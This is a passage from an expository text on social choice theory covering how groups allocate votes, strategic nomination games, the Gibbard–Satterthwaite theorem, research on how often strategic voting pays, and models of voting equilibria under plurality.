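At p = 0.525, group 1 expects 0.399 from either rule. If it could allocate its votes after learning which case had occurred, it would expect 0.76 × 0.525 + 0.84 × 0.475 = 0.798, twice as much. With two alternatives, this information would not help a group choose its rule, because winner-take-all is best whatever the other groups do.

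Correlation between the groups' opinions also matters with three alternatives, although it makes no difference to the two-alternative proof. If *a* tends to be popular in both groups 1 and 2 at once, a lead for *a* in group 1 is evidence for case 2, and so a reason to favour winner-take-all.

The best rule also depends on how much members like their second choice. If a second choice is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6, the group's average payoff is 0.68 from *a* and 0.52 from *b*, and the proportional rule is better than winner-take-all only when *p* is above about 0.567. At *p* = 0.55, group 1 should use the proportional rule in the original example but winner-take-all here, even though no member's ranking has changed.

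The proportional rule elects *b* in case 1 only because 40 percent of six votes is more than two, so the example does not support the rule in general. If group 1 split 70 to 30, the rule would give *a* 4.2 votes and *b* 1.8, and *c* would win in both cases. A group that expected case 1 would do better to give *b* at least three votes regardless of the split. Strategic members might produce a similar result by themselves, and a top-level rule that selected the median alternative would change the calculation.

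### Groups that nominate candidates

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) proves a theorem that holds only when there are at least three alternatives. It compares two tests of whether groups of voters can manipulate a rule that uses only voters' first choices. A rule passes the strict test if no group can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. The weaker test considers only misreports whose advantage a group can recognise from the results they leave possible. With three or more alternatives, any such rule that passes the weaker test also passes the strict one, but with two, some rules pass the weaker test even though a single voter can gain by misreporting. The proof relies on a third alternative, so it does not work when there are only two.

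Research on how groups nominate candidates shows that a guarantee that holds for two competitors can also fail when a third is added. Lin, Lu and Chen (2020), in *How Good Is a Two-Party Election Game?*, modelled two parties that each choose one of their own candidates to run. Lin, Lu and colleagues later extended the model to any number of groups in *A Computational Analysis of Strategic Nominations*. These groups could be parties or, for example, the research groups in a computer science department that is hiring a professor.

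#### The nomination game

Each candidate would bring a certain amount of utility to the members of each group. The sum across all groups is the candidate's social utility, and a candidate with more of it has at least as good a chance of winning. The model does not describe individual votes. One formula for the chance of winning, called softmax, is

pᵢ = e^(uᵢ/β) / ( e^(u₁/β) + e^(u₂/β) + … + e^(uₘ/β) )

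Here uᵢ is the social utility of group *i*'s nominee, *m* is the number of groups and β is an upper limit on social utility. Even a weak candidate has some chance under this formula.

A group's payoff is the expected utility of its own members, including what they get when another group's nominee wins. A group may therefore have to choose between the candidate its members like best and one with wider appeal. Both papers focus on "egoistic" games, in which each group prefers any of its own candidates to any candidate of another group.

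A set of nominations is stable if no group can gain by changing only its own nominee. Game theorists call this a pure equilibrium because each group picks one candidate instead of choosing at random. Lin, Lu and Chen proved that a pure equilibrium always exists for two egoistic parties under the softmax formula.

#### A counterexample with three groups

With three groups, the guarantee fails. Lin and colleagues give an example in which each group has two possible nominees and β is 100.

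| Candidate | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Utility to group 3 | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's first | 29 | 4 | 21 | 54 |
| Group 1's second | 27 | 43 | 3 | 73 |
| Group 2's first | 23 | 59 | 7 | 89 |
| Group 2's second | 3 | 57 | 38 | 98 |
| Group 3's first | 8 | 32 | 54 | 94 |
| Group 3's second | 20 | 13 | 53 | 86 |

Group 3 does better with its first candidate whatever the others do. That leaves four combinations of nominees from groups 1 and 2. The table gives group 1's payoff, then group 2's.

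| | Group 2 nominates its first candidate | Group 2 nominates its second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 nominates its first candidate | 18.81, 34.64 | 11.27, 34.67 |
| Group 1 nominates its second candidate | 18.74, 44.53 | 11.58, 44.25 |

If both groups nominate their first candidates, group 2 gains by switching to its second. Group 1 then gains by switching to its second, raising its payoff from 11.27 to 11.58. Group 2 now prefers to return to its first candidate, and group 1 then prefers to do the same, which restores the original nominations. None of the four combinations is therefore stable.

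Group 1's choice of nominee depends on how bad it would be to lose to group 2. If group 2 runs its first candidate, who is worth 23 to group 1, group 1 can risk running its own favourite. If group 2 runs its second candidate, who is worth only 3, group 1 does better to run its stronger nominee. Lin, Lu and Chen proved that with two parties, at least one step in such a loop is always impossible. Their proof relies on any chance of winning that one party gains coming from the other. With three groups, it comes from both rivals, and group 1 may value their candidates very differently. The allocation example is similar, since a vote for *a* may come at the expense of *b* or *c*, and the group is not indifferent between them.

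The counterexample shows that stability is not guaranteed, but it does not show that instability is common. Group 2's first switch raises its payoff by only about a tenth of one percent, so even a small loss from changing nominees would stop the loop. The result also depends on how candidates' social utilities determine their chances of winning.

| How the winner is determined | Two egoistic groups | Three or more egoistic groups |
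|---|---|---|
| The nominee with the highest social utility always wins | Stable nominations always exist | Stable nominations always exist |
| Softmax | Stable nominations always exist | They may not exist |
| Chances are proportional to social utility | They may not exist | They may not exist |

Adding a third group makes the difference to stability only under softmax. If the nominee with the highest social utility always wins, a group that has the strongest candidate can win by nominating them, whatever the other groups do. If each nominee's chance of winning is proportional to their social utility, stability can already fail with two groups.

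Lin and colleagues prove that stable nominations still exist under all three formulas if, in every group except possibly one, its members' favourite candidate also has the highest social utility of that group's candidates. These groups can nominate their favourites, and the remaining group can then choose its best reply.

The assumption that higher social utility improves a candidate's chances also has weaker support with three groups. Lin and colleagues tested it by simulating 100-voter elections 1,000 times each. When voters chose between two groups according to a softmax formula, the rank correlation between a group's advantage in total utility and its estimated chance of winning was 0.71. With three groups, it was 0.32. The correlation would be 1 if the estimated chance of winning always rose with the utility advantage, although random variation in the simulations can lower it.

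Even when stable nominations exist, the welfare guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. Lin and colleagues compare the highest total utility that any set of nominees could produce with the total in the worst pure equilibrium. They prove that, for egoistic groups and any of the three formulas, this ratio is at most the number of groups. When the nominee with the highest social utility always wins, some games come arbitrarily close to that limit, so the worst equilibrium can yield little more than half of the attainable total with two groups and little more than a third with three.

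## Whether members can be expected to vote sincerely

With three or more alternatives, no acceptable rule makes a sincere vote the best choice for every member in every situation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved this independently. How much their theorem matters to a group depends on how often a member could get a result they prefer by voting insincerely, and on whether members could work out which insincere vote to cast.

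### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings into a decision, under three conditions:

- The rule always picks exactly one winner, and chance plays no part.
- At least three alternatives can actually win. Having three on the ballot is not enough.
- Voters may submit any strict ranking of the alternatives.

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which the same voter's favourite among the attainable alternatives always wins. Under every other rule, some voter can gain by submitting a false ranking in at least one situation.

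The theorem applies to the proportional rule as well as to winner-take-all, even though the proportional rule picks no winner within the group. Once the other groups have fixed their votes, each combination of rankings inside the group leads to one overall winner. If the group can bring about at least three different winners and no member is a dictator, some member will sometimes gain from submitting a false ranking.

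Changing the form of the ballot does not help. Osborne considers ballots of any form and supposes that each voter has a best way to fill one in, whatever the others do. An official could then ask voters for their rankings and fill in the ballots for them. That procedure would be a strategy-proof rule based on rankings, so the theorem would apply to it.

### A proof for two voters and three alternatives

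The following proof is based on one by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. It starts with a strategy-proof rule for two voters under which each of three alternatives can win. Voter 2's menu is the set of alternatives that voter 2 can make win once voter 1 has cast a ballot, and it may exclude some of the three.

1. *The winner is voter 2's favourite on the menu.* Otherwise voter 2 would gain by casting whichever ballot elects that favourite. The same is true of voter 1 when voter 2's ballot is fixed.
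2. *Voter 1's first choice is always on the menu.* Call it *x*. Since *x* can win, some pair of ballots elects it. If voter 2 casts the ballot from that pair, *x* is within voter 1's reach, so by step 1 a sincere ballot from voter 1 also elects it. Voter 2 therefore has a way to elect *x*.
3. *The menu depends only on voter 1's first choice.* Suppose that two ballots both put *x* first, but only one leaves *z* on the menu. If voter 2 ranks *z* first and *x* second, that ballot elects *z* and the other elects *x*. A voter 1 whose sincere ballot elects *z* would gain by casting the other.
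4. *The menu has either one alternative or all three.* Suppose that putting *x* first left *x* and *y* on the menu but not *z*. Let voter 1's ranking be *x*, *z*, *y* and voter 2's be *z*, *y*, *x*. Then *y* wins. But if voter 1 put *z* first, *z* would be on the menu and would win, and voter 1 prefers *z* to *y*.
5. *Every menu has the same size.* Suppose that putting *x* first left only *x*, while putting *y* first left all three. Let voter 1's ranking be *y*, *x*, *z* and voter 2's favourite be *z*. Then *z* wins, and voter 1 would gain by putting *x* first.

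If every menu has one alternative, voter 1's favourite always wins, and if every menu has all three, voter 2's favourite always wins, so the rule is a dictatorship in both cases.

Steps 4 and 5 both need a third alternative. With only *a* and *b*, a group could use the rule that *a* wins unless both voters choose *b*. The menu then has one alternative if voter 1 chooses *a* and two if voter 1 chooses *b*, but neither voter can gain from a false vote and neither is a dictator. Step 5 fails here because voter 2 has no *z* to choose.

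Osborne proves the theorem for any number of voters by using the rule to build a group ranking. To compare *x* with *y*, he moves both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping their relative order, and checks which one wins. If the rule is strategy-proof and elects any alternative that all voters rank first, these comparisons are transitive, and each depends only on how voters rank *x* against *y*. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then implies that the group ranking always matches the same voter's ranking. The third alternative matters here because transitivity places no restriction on a single pair.

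### A false ranking under the Borda rule

In the earlier example with seven voters and four alternatives, *b* won the Borda count with 13 points and *c* came second with 12. Voter 4's true ranking is *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*. If voter 4 instead submits *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*, moving *c*'s strongest rival to the bottom, *b* falls to 11 points, *a* rises to 10 and *d* to 9, and *c* wins with 12. Voter 4 therefore gets their first choice instead of their second by submitting a false ranking.

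This result is not necessarily worse for the group. Alternative *c* is the Condorcet winner, so four of the seven voters prefer it to *b*. The theorem shows that a voter can sometimes get a preferred result by submitting a false ranking, but it does not show that this harms the group.

The theorem also does not establish that voters would find the false rankings that help them. Voter 4 had to know that *b* was only one point ahead of *c* and that the other six voters would not change their ballots. The theorem guarantees only one situation in which a false ranking helps the voter, so it does not establish how common such situations are.

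### Relaxing the conditions

Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it. One can restrict the rankings voters may have. For example, choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked. One can also let chance affect the result, allow several winners, or require only that a sincere vote be best on average.

#### Chance

A voting rule that uses chance is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind their true one. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains, Gibbard showed in 1977 that every such rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two alternatives to win. For example, a group could draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them, but it might then elect something that every member likes less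 than an alternative it did not draw. A strategy-proof rule that never produces such a result must pick a dictator at random.

A group could at least treat its members equally by drawing one ballot at random and giving its whole weight to the first choice on it. An alternative that was the first choice of 60 percent of members would then get the weight 60 percent of the time. But the member whose ballot is drawn might still have wanted to vote strategically because of the other groups. If the member's favourite had no chance in the larger decision, the member might do better by giving the group's weight to a second choice.

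#### Several winners

A theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz covers voting rules that can return more than one winner. It applies when at least three alternatives can each win alone and no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking, whether the voter judges a set of winners by its best member or its worst. There is then one voter whose favourite is always among the winners. If the rule also treats voters equally, the winners include every voter's favourite, so a divided group would still have to choose among them.

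#### Truthfulness on average

Members rarely know exactly how the others will vote. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if a sincere ballot is best on average for each voter, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others vote sincerely. The studies below use a stricter version, which requires this for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking.

*Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) shows that many rules pass this test if each voter thinks the others are equally likely to hold any ranking. But this depends on the probabilities being exactly equal. For almost all beliefs under which voters' rankings are independent, the only rules that pass and always elect a unanimous favourite are dictatorships.

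Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, use part of a rule for two voters to explain why. They write *abc* for the ranking that puts *a* first, *b* second and *c* third.

| First voter submits | *a* wins if the second voter submits |
|---|---|
| *abc* | *abc*, *bca* or *cab* |
| *acb* | *bac* or *bca* |

Suppose the first voter cares almost only about electing *a*. If the voter's true ranking is *abc*, a sincere ballot is best only if the second voter is at least as likely to submit *abc* or *cab* as *bac*. If it is *acb*, the reverse must hold. If the first voter's beliefs about the second are the same in both cases, sincerity can be best in both only if the first voter considers the two chances exactly equal, and even the slightest change in beliefs breaks the equality. But if the first voter's own ranking affects those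 beliefs, both conditions can hold without exact equality.

Bhargava and colleagues therefore assume that beliefs are positively correlated. Each voter thinks the others are more likely to all share his or her top alternative, or top two, than to all agree on something else. A large class of rules, including those that award points by rank, then pass the test for some such beliefs and for all beliefs close to them. *Correction to "Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs"* (Bose and Roy, 2022) gives a counterexample to one of Bhargava and colleagues' theorems and a new condition that such rules must meet.

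Majumdar and Sen (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, proved that an efficient rule must be dictatorial if it is to meet the stricter requirement that sincere voting be best on average for every positively correlated belief. Letting the rule use chance helps a little. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* shows that, with two voters, some such rules can treat voters equally, be efficient and make sincere voting best on average for typical independent beliefs, without simply picking a dictator at random.

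*Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (Halpern, Li and Procaccia, 2023) has the most relevant result for a group that counts first choices. It proves that under plurality, voters can expect to do best by voting sincerely if they think their own favourite tends to do better than its rivals. More exactly, if two possible counts of the other votes are identical except that the totals of *a* and *b* are swapped, a voter whose favourite is *a* must consider the count with *a* ahead at least as likely as the other. Then for every situation in which a vote for *b* would help, there is another, at least as likely, in which a vote for *a* would help more.

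Halpern and colleagues also considered voters who believe that the others' rankings scatter around a shared true ranking. With three candidates and enough voters, plurality is the only rule awarding points by rank that passes the test for sincere voting under all such beliefs.

But polls can easily make this condition fail. A member who has read that *a* is a distant third no longer thinks *a* is as likely to be ahead of *b* as behind it. The result is therefore some reason to expect sincere votes in a committee whose members vote without knowing one another's opinions, but much less reason to expect them in an American state after months of polling.

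### How often a false ranking pays

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, investigated whether opportunities to gain from a false ranking could be rare enough to ignore. They assumed that each voter is equally likely to have any of the six rankings of the three alternatives. They measured how far a rule is from the exceptions to the theorem by ε, the smallest share of situations in which the winner would have to be changed to make the rule a dictatorship or leave only two possible winners.

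If a randomly chosen one of *n* voters submits a random ranking, the chance that this voter gains is at least

Cε⁶/n

where *C* is a fixed but extremely small positive number. For a given ε, the chance can shrink as the group grows, but no faster than 1/*n*.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number *k* of alternatives from three upwards. They proved that some voter can gain in at least this share of situations:

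ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

For ten voters, three alternatives and ε = 0.1, this bound is about one in 10²⁰⁰. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible bound. Their theorem shows that opportunities do not decline exponentially fast as voters or alternatives are added, but it does not show how common they are in practice.

Friedgut and colleagues point out that under plurality, any one of n voters can gain by voting insincerely in at most a share of situations proportional to 1/√n. A single member of a large group therefore seldom has anything to gain. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, summarise earlier results on members who act together, for voters with independent opinions. As n grows, the chance that these members can change the result to their advantage approaches zero if their number grows more slowly than √n, and one if it grows faster.

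#### Simulated factions

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, estimated how often some set of voters could elect a candidate they all prefer by misreporting their preferences together. He compared eight rules using three sources of preferences:

- In a spatial model, voters prefer candidates who are closer to them on several issues. The figures below are for 99 voters and four issues.
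- In a random model, all rankings are equally likely. The figures below are again for 99 voters.
- In the American National Election Studies, survey respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage built contests from every possible combination of the politicians in each presidential election year's survey from 1968 to 2008.

The table gives the percentage of elections in which a faction could succeed.

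| Rule | How it picks the winner | Spatial, 3 candidates | Random, 3 candidates | Survey, 3 candidates | Survey, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with fewest first choices | 3.1 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Two-round runoff | Majority vote between the two with most first choices | 3.2 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Minimax | Smallest number of opponents in the candidate's worst pairwise contest | 19.8 | 95.1 | 28.0 | 56.8 |
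| Plurality | Most first choices | 21.2 | 95.1 | 28.9 | 69.6 |
| Coombs | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with most last places | 39.7 | 99.8 | 65.7 | 98.5 |
| Borda | Most points by rank | 44.9 | 99.0 | 55.3 | 92.1 |
| Range voting | Highest total score | 46.9 | 99.0 | 58.7 | 92.8 |
| Approval voting | Most approvals | 47.2 | 98.6 | 57.8 | 88.2 |

The random model produces very high figures because it makes the candidates almost equally popular, so the winner's lead is small compared with the number of voters who prefer some other candidate. The survey figures are a better guide to real opinion. Judging by them, a faction could have gained by voting insincerely under plurality in nearly three in ten contests among three politicians.

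These figures are still closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because Green-Armytage assumed that a faction knows everyone's preferences and acts as one, and that other voters do not respond. But in 94 to 97 percent of the vulnerable elections, the faction could succeed just by ranking its preferred challenger first and the sincere winner last.

Under plurality, the only way to vote strategically is to abandon a favourite for a candidate with a better chance of winning. Ranking a rival lower has no effect, because plurality counts only first choices. Both tactics can work under Borda, so a group that switches from plurality to Borda to use its members' full rankings also gives them more ways to misreport their preferences.

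#### Neural networks with limited information

A committee member is more like a single voter with incomplete information. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks, computer models that learn from examples, to vote strategically. The networks came in 26 sizes and were trained on eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

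Each network received one voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as each candidate's number of first choices or only the winner under sincere voting. It then produced a ranking to submit, while all other voters voted sincerely. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain over a sincere ballot as a share of the utility difference between the voter's best and worst candidates, and compared it with the gain of an ideal voter who knows every ballot.

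In two of the three models of opinion, large enough networks learned to gain by voting insincerely under all eight methods, given only the winner of each pairwise majority vote. The gains varied greatly by method. Borda was highly vulnerable, while instant runoff was quite resistant, even though a voter with full information could exploit it. In the third model, which places voters and candidates on a plane, even the best networks could not gain under three of the methods, including minimax.

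The type of information also mattered. With six candidates, voters who knew only the first-choice totals could gain by voting strategically under plurality, but not under the other methods, except perhaps slightly under Borda. A group that publishes only first-choice polls therefore gives members what they need to vote strategically under plurality, but much less of what they need under most ranked methods.

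Overall, minimax and Split Cycle were the least vulnerable methods. Split Cycle elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it disregards the narrowest majority in each cycle. Green-Armytage had found instant runoff much less vulnerable than minimax, but he studied factions with full information rather than individuals with partial information. The best method for a group therefore depends on whether it expects organised factions or members acting alone. Neither study measures what happens when everybody votes strategically.

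### Strategic votes that backfire

Members with the same preferences have the same reason to vote strategically, but they may not know how many of them will do so. Slinko and White assume that everyone with different preferences votes sincerely. They call a strategic vote unsafe if it could give the like-minded members a worse result than sincere voting would, because too many or too few of them cast it.

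In the seven-voter Borda example, voters 4 and 5 both rank the alternatives *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*, and either can elect *c* by moving *b* to the bottom. Whether both can safely do this depends on where they put *a*.

| Ballots | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 9 | 13 | 12 | 8 | *b* |
| One submits *c*, *a*, *d*, *b* | 11 | 11 | 12 | 8 | *c* |
| Both submit *c*, *a*, *d*, *b* | 13 | 9 | 12 | 8 | *a* |
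| One submits *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* | 10 | 11 | 12 | 9 | *c* |
| Both submit *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* | 11 | 9 | 12 | 10 | *c* |

If both put *a* second, they elect the alternative they like least. Slinko and White call this overshooting. In a larger example of theirs, 94 voters choose among three alternatives by the Borda rule, and 17 of them rank the alternatives *A*, *B*, *C*. Sincere votes elect *B*. If four to eight of the 17 submit *A*, *C*, *B* instead, *A* wins, but if ten or more do, *C* wins.

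Voting strategically can also leave voters worse off if too few of them do it, which Slinko and White call undershooting. In their example with 41 voters and five alternatives, some voters rank the alternatives *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *E*, and sincere voting elects *C*. If at least eight of these voters submit the ranking *B*, *A*, *D*, *C*, *E* instead, they elect *B*, their second choice. If only two to six do so, they take enough points from *C* to elect *E*, their last choice.

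The risk that a strategic vote will produce a worse result may keep some members sincere, but a group cannot rely on this entirely under any rule. Slinko and White proved that, when at least three alternatives can win, every rule except a dictatorship lets a single voter gain in some situation by casting a safe strategic vote.

Under plurality, a strategic vote is always safe in this sense. Moving votes from a losing favourite to a second candidate can only help the second candidate win or leave the result unchanged. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters who preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush could safely have voted for Gore. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, while 97,488 people there voted for Nader.

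Plurality voters can still frustrate each other if their preferences differ. Slinko and White give an example with four voters in which ties are broken in favor of *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*.

| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* | *b* | *c* | *c* |
| Second | *b* | *a* | *a* | *b* |
| Last | *c* | *c* | *b* | *a* |

If everyone votes sincerely, *c* wins. Voter 1 can elect *b* by voting for it instead, and voter 2 can likewise elect *a*. Each would rather the other switched, but if both switch, *a* and *b* again have one vote each and *c* wins.

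## Working out how strategic members vote under each internal rule

Predictions of strategic votes usually rely on the fact that a vote matters only when it is pivotal. A strategic member considers which close results are most likely and votes as if one of them had occurred.

### What a vote is worth

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. In a plurality election, let p(x,y) be the chance that *x* and *y* are so close at the top that one vote would decide between them, and let u(x) be the voter's utility if *x* wins. A vote for *x* is then worth

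the sum, over every other alternative y, of p(x,y) × ( u(x) − u(y) )

Suppose a voter's utility is 1 if *a* wins, 0.6 if *b* wins and 0 if *c* wins. If two alternatives are in a close race, the chance that they are *b* and *c* is 0.8, and the chance is 0.1 for each of the other two pairs.

| Vote for | Race between *a* and *b* | Race between *a* and *c* | Race between *b* and *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
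| *a* | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| *b* | 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.44 |
| *c* | 0 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.10 | 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48 | −0.58 |

A vote for *b* is worth about three times as much as a vote for *a*, the voter's favourite. If *b*, the second choice, were worth only 0.2 to the voter, a vote for *a* would be worth 0.18 and a vote for *b* 0.08, so the voter would stay with *a*.

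Only the relative chances of the close races affect how a strategic voter ranks the three votes. The ranking would be the same if every close race were a million times less likely, so a voter who loses nothing by voting can be strategic even if they think a tie is very unlikely.

In a large electorate, the relative chances of different close races become extreme, because the chance of each shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows, but at a different rate. *One Person, Many Votes* (Bouton and Castanheira, 2008) gives an example in which the rates for two close races differ by 0.01, so that with 10,000 voters one race is about 10⁴⁴ times as likely as the other. Nearly every voter's decision then depends on the most likely race, and how much they like their second choice hardly matters, though it still does in a committee of twenty.

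*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) criticises the method because its calculation requires numerical utilities, not just a ranking of the candidates.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

Strategic voters consider how likely each close race is, but those chances depend on how everybody votes. Myerson and Weber therefore define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their expectations about close races and the result confirms those expectations. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and under plurality there are often several.

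Suppose 35 percent of voters rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, 25 percent rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, and 40 percent want *c* and are indifferent between *a* and *b*. If everyone votes sincerely, *c* wins. Strategic voting has three possible results in a large electorate.

| Voters expect a close race between | Votes for *a* | Votes for *b* | Votes for *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *c* | 60% | 0 | 40% | *a* |
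| *b* and *c* | 0 | 60% | 40% | *b* |
| *c* and either of the others | About 30% | About 30% | 40% | *c* |

In the first two equilibria, one alternative loses all its votes because nobody expects it to be in contention. Political scientists call them Duvergerian, after Maurice Duverger, who observed that plurality elections tend to have only two serious contenders. The second exists even though *a* is more popular than *b*.

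The third is much less plausible. For *a* and *b* to stay level, about a seventh of those who prefer *a* have to vote for *b*, the less popular of the two. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, explains why this balance is unstable. If either challenger falls slightly behind, voters take it less seriously and it keeps losing votes until it has none.

Self-confirming expectations can also keep alternatives that nobody likes in contention. Myerson describes an election in which the left and the right each have a corrupt party and an honest one. If everyone expects a close race between the two corrupt parties, a vote for an honest party will almost certainly have no effect. Voters on both sides therefore keep voting for the corrupt parties, even though they would all prefer the equilibrium in which the honest parties get the votes.

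A group that knows its members' preferences exactly may still be unable to predict their votes. It also has to know which alternatives they expect to be in a close race, or have a reason to rule out all but one equilibrium.

### Selecting an equilibrium

A poll is one way to settle how voters expect others to vote. *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) assumes that every voter sees the current totals, thinks each of the other ballots has a small probability of changing, and chooses the ballot that does best in the most likely situations where it would change the outcome. All voters revise their ballots at the same time.

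If the first poll is sincere and the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes, or two when there are only three candidates, a single revision is enough. Everyone then supports whichever of the two leaders they prefer, and nobody wants to change again. In the example above, a sincere poll of 100 voters puts *c* first and *a* second, so the supporters of *b* move to *a*, which wins by 60 votes to 40.

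When polls are closer, voters may never settle on how to vote. Weigel and colleagues construct three-candidate elections in which voters keep revising their votes forever, and in some of these the winner alternates from one poll to the next. With random preferences, the probability of a poll close enough to cause this problem is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of voters, so it is a greater concern for small groups than for large ones.

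*Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (Messner and Polborn, 2005) combines two other tests. An equilibrium must survive a small chance that any vote goes uncounted, and voters with the same preferences must be able to coordinate.

| | 2 voters | 3 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *A* | *B* | *C* |
| Second | *B* | *A* | *A* |
| Last | *C* | *C* | *B* |

More than half the voters rank *C* first. But if the first five vote for *B* and the other six split evenly between *A* and *C*, *B* wins with five votes to three each for *A* and *C*. None of the six can change the result alone, and nobody is voting for their last choice. If votes can go uncounted, however, one of the three who voted for *A* gains by switching to *C*, because losing a single vote for *B* would then produce a tie between *B* and *C*.

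Messner and Polborn prove that under the first test alone, at most two candidates receive votes. Adding coordination often leaves a single outcome, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Under plurality, however, the Condorcet winner may not be an equilibrium winner.

### Voters with different information

Real plurality elections are often neither two-way races nor exact ties for second place. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) discusses the 1970 Senate election in New York, which the conservative James Buckley won with 38.8 percent. Two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, received 36.8 and 24.3 percent. To beat Buckley, one of them needed 63.5 percent of the liberal vote, but Ottinger got 60.2 percent.

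Myatt explains such results by dropping the assumption that all voters have the same information. In this model each voter dislikes the front-runner and has a private impression, perhaps from talking to friends, of which challenger is more popular. A voter supports challenger 1 if

u₁ × Pr(challenger 1 is one vote short) > u₂ × Pr(challenger 2 is one vote short)

where u₁ and u₂ are the voter's gains from a win by each challenger. Strategic voting by others makes a voter more cautious. When others respond strongly to their impressions, even a small lead in popularity can give a challenger enough votes to win. The situations in which the two challengers fall one vote short then differ only slightly in the challengers' true popularity, and a voter with a rough impression can hardly tell which is more likely. That weakens the reason to desert a favourite.

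The result is a single equilibrium with limited strategic voting, in which some people switch towards the wrong challenger because their information misled them. An unexpected prediction is that, for a given distance between the challengers, strategic voting increases as the disliked front-runner's winning margin grows.

Myatt applied the model to the 1997 British general election, using 270 English constituencies where the Conservatives won between a third and half of the three main parties' combined vote. The calculation depends on how much of the variation in voters' opinions is between local communities rather than within them. The larger that share, the less voters learn about the whole constituency from their neighbours.

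| Share of variation due to community | Conservative seats lost to strategic voting | At-risk voters who vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 35.8% |
| 20% | 47 | 26.3% |
| 50% | 18 | 14.6% |

An at-risk voter prefers the weaker challenger but knows that the other one is stronger. The middle row is close to Stephen Fisher's survey estimate of 24.4 percent, although Fisher used all English constituencies. The agreement is encouraging but not a strong test, because Myatt chose 20 percent as an illustration and other values give very different answers. The calculation also assumes that all Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters ranked the Conservatives last, but many Liberal Democrats did not.

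Limited strategic voting also requires private information to matter more than public information. If a public poll is precise enough, voters in Myatt's model tend to rally completely behind one challenger, as in the older models. Bouton and Ogden (2017) point out in *Group-based Voting in Multicandidate Elections* that such Duvergerian equilibria exist even without a poll. Myatt excludes them by considering only equilibria in which both challengers keep some support.

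### Factions that move together

Bouton and Ogden replace individual voters with sets of like-minded voters who act as one. They call these sets groups, but the sets are factions within an electorate and do not hold weight of their own. In the basic model, two factions prefer both *A* and *B* to *C* but disagree about which of the two is better, and a third faction, with between a third and half of the voters, supports *C*.

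A whole faction can change the candidates' chances noticeably, so the strength of its preferences matters even in a large electorate. The basic model has two kinds of equilibrium, sincere and Duvergerian, and no election has both. Sincere voting is more likely when the factions care a lot about the difference between *A* and *B* and little about the difference between their second choice and *C*. It is also more likely when *C* has few supporters and the majority splits evenly.

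The model therefore predicts how many candidates will get votes, which the individual model cannot do. But the prediction depends on who belongs to which faction. If voters have enough different rankings of the candidates, sincere voting and coordination can both be equilibria again.

Bernhardt, Krasa and Squintani (2023), in *Political Competition and Strategic Voting in Multi-Candidate Elections*, let voters form coalitions instead of assigning them to fixed factions. Their voters care about the result but also get some satisfaction from supporting their favourite candidate. A coalition can form only if each member expects to do better than if they all voted for their favourites. Several equilibria can remain, and a small change in the candidates' strength may move many votes at once. So a group with well-organised factions is easier to predict than one whose members are still looking for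 allies.

### A divided majority that needs to pool information

Members who want the same thing may still disagree because they have different information about which alternative would work better. The published version of *One Person, Many Votes* (Bouton and Castanheira 2012) studies a majority divided in this way that faces a minority united behind a third alternative.

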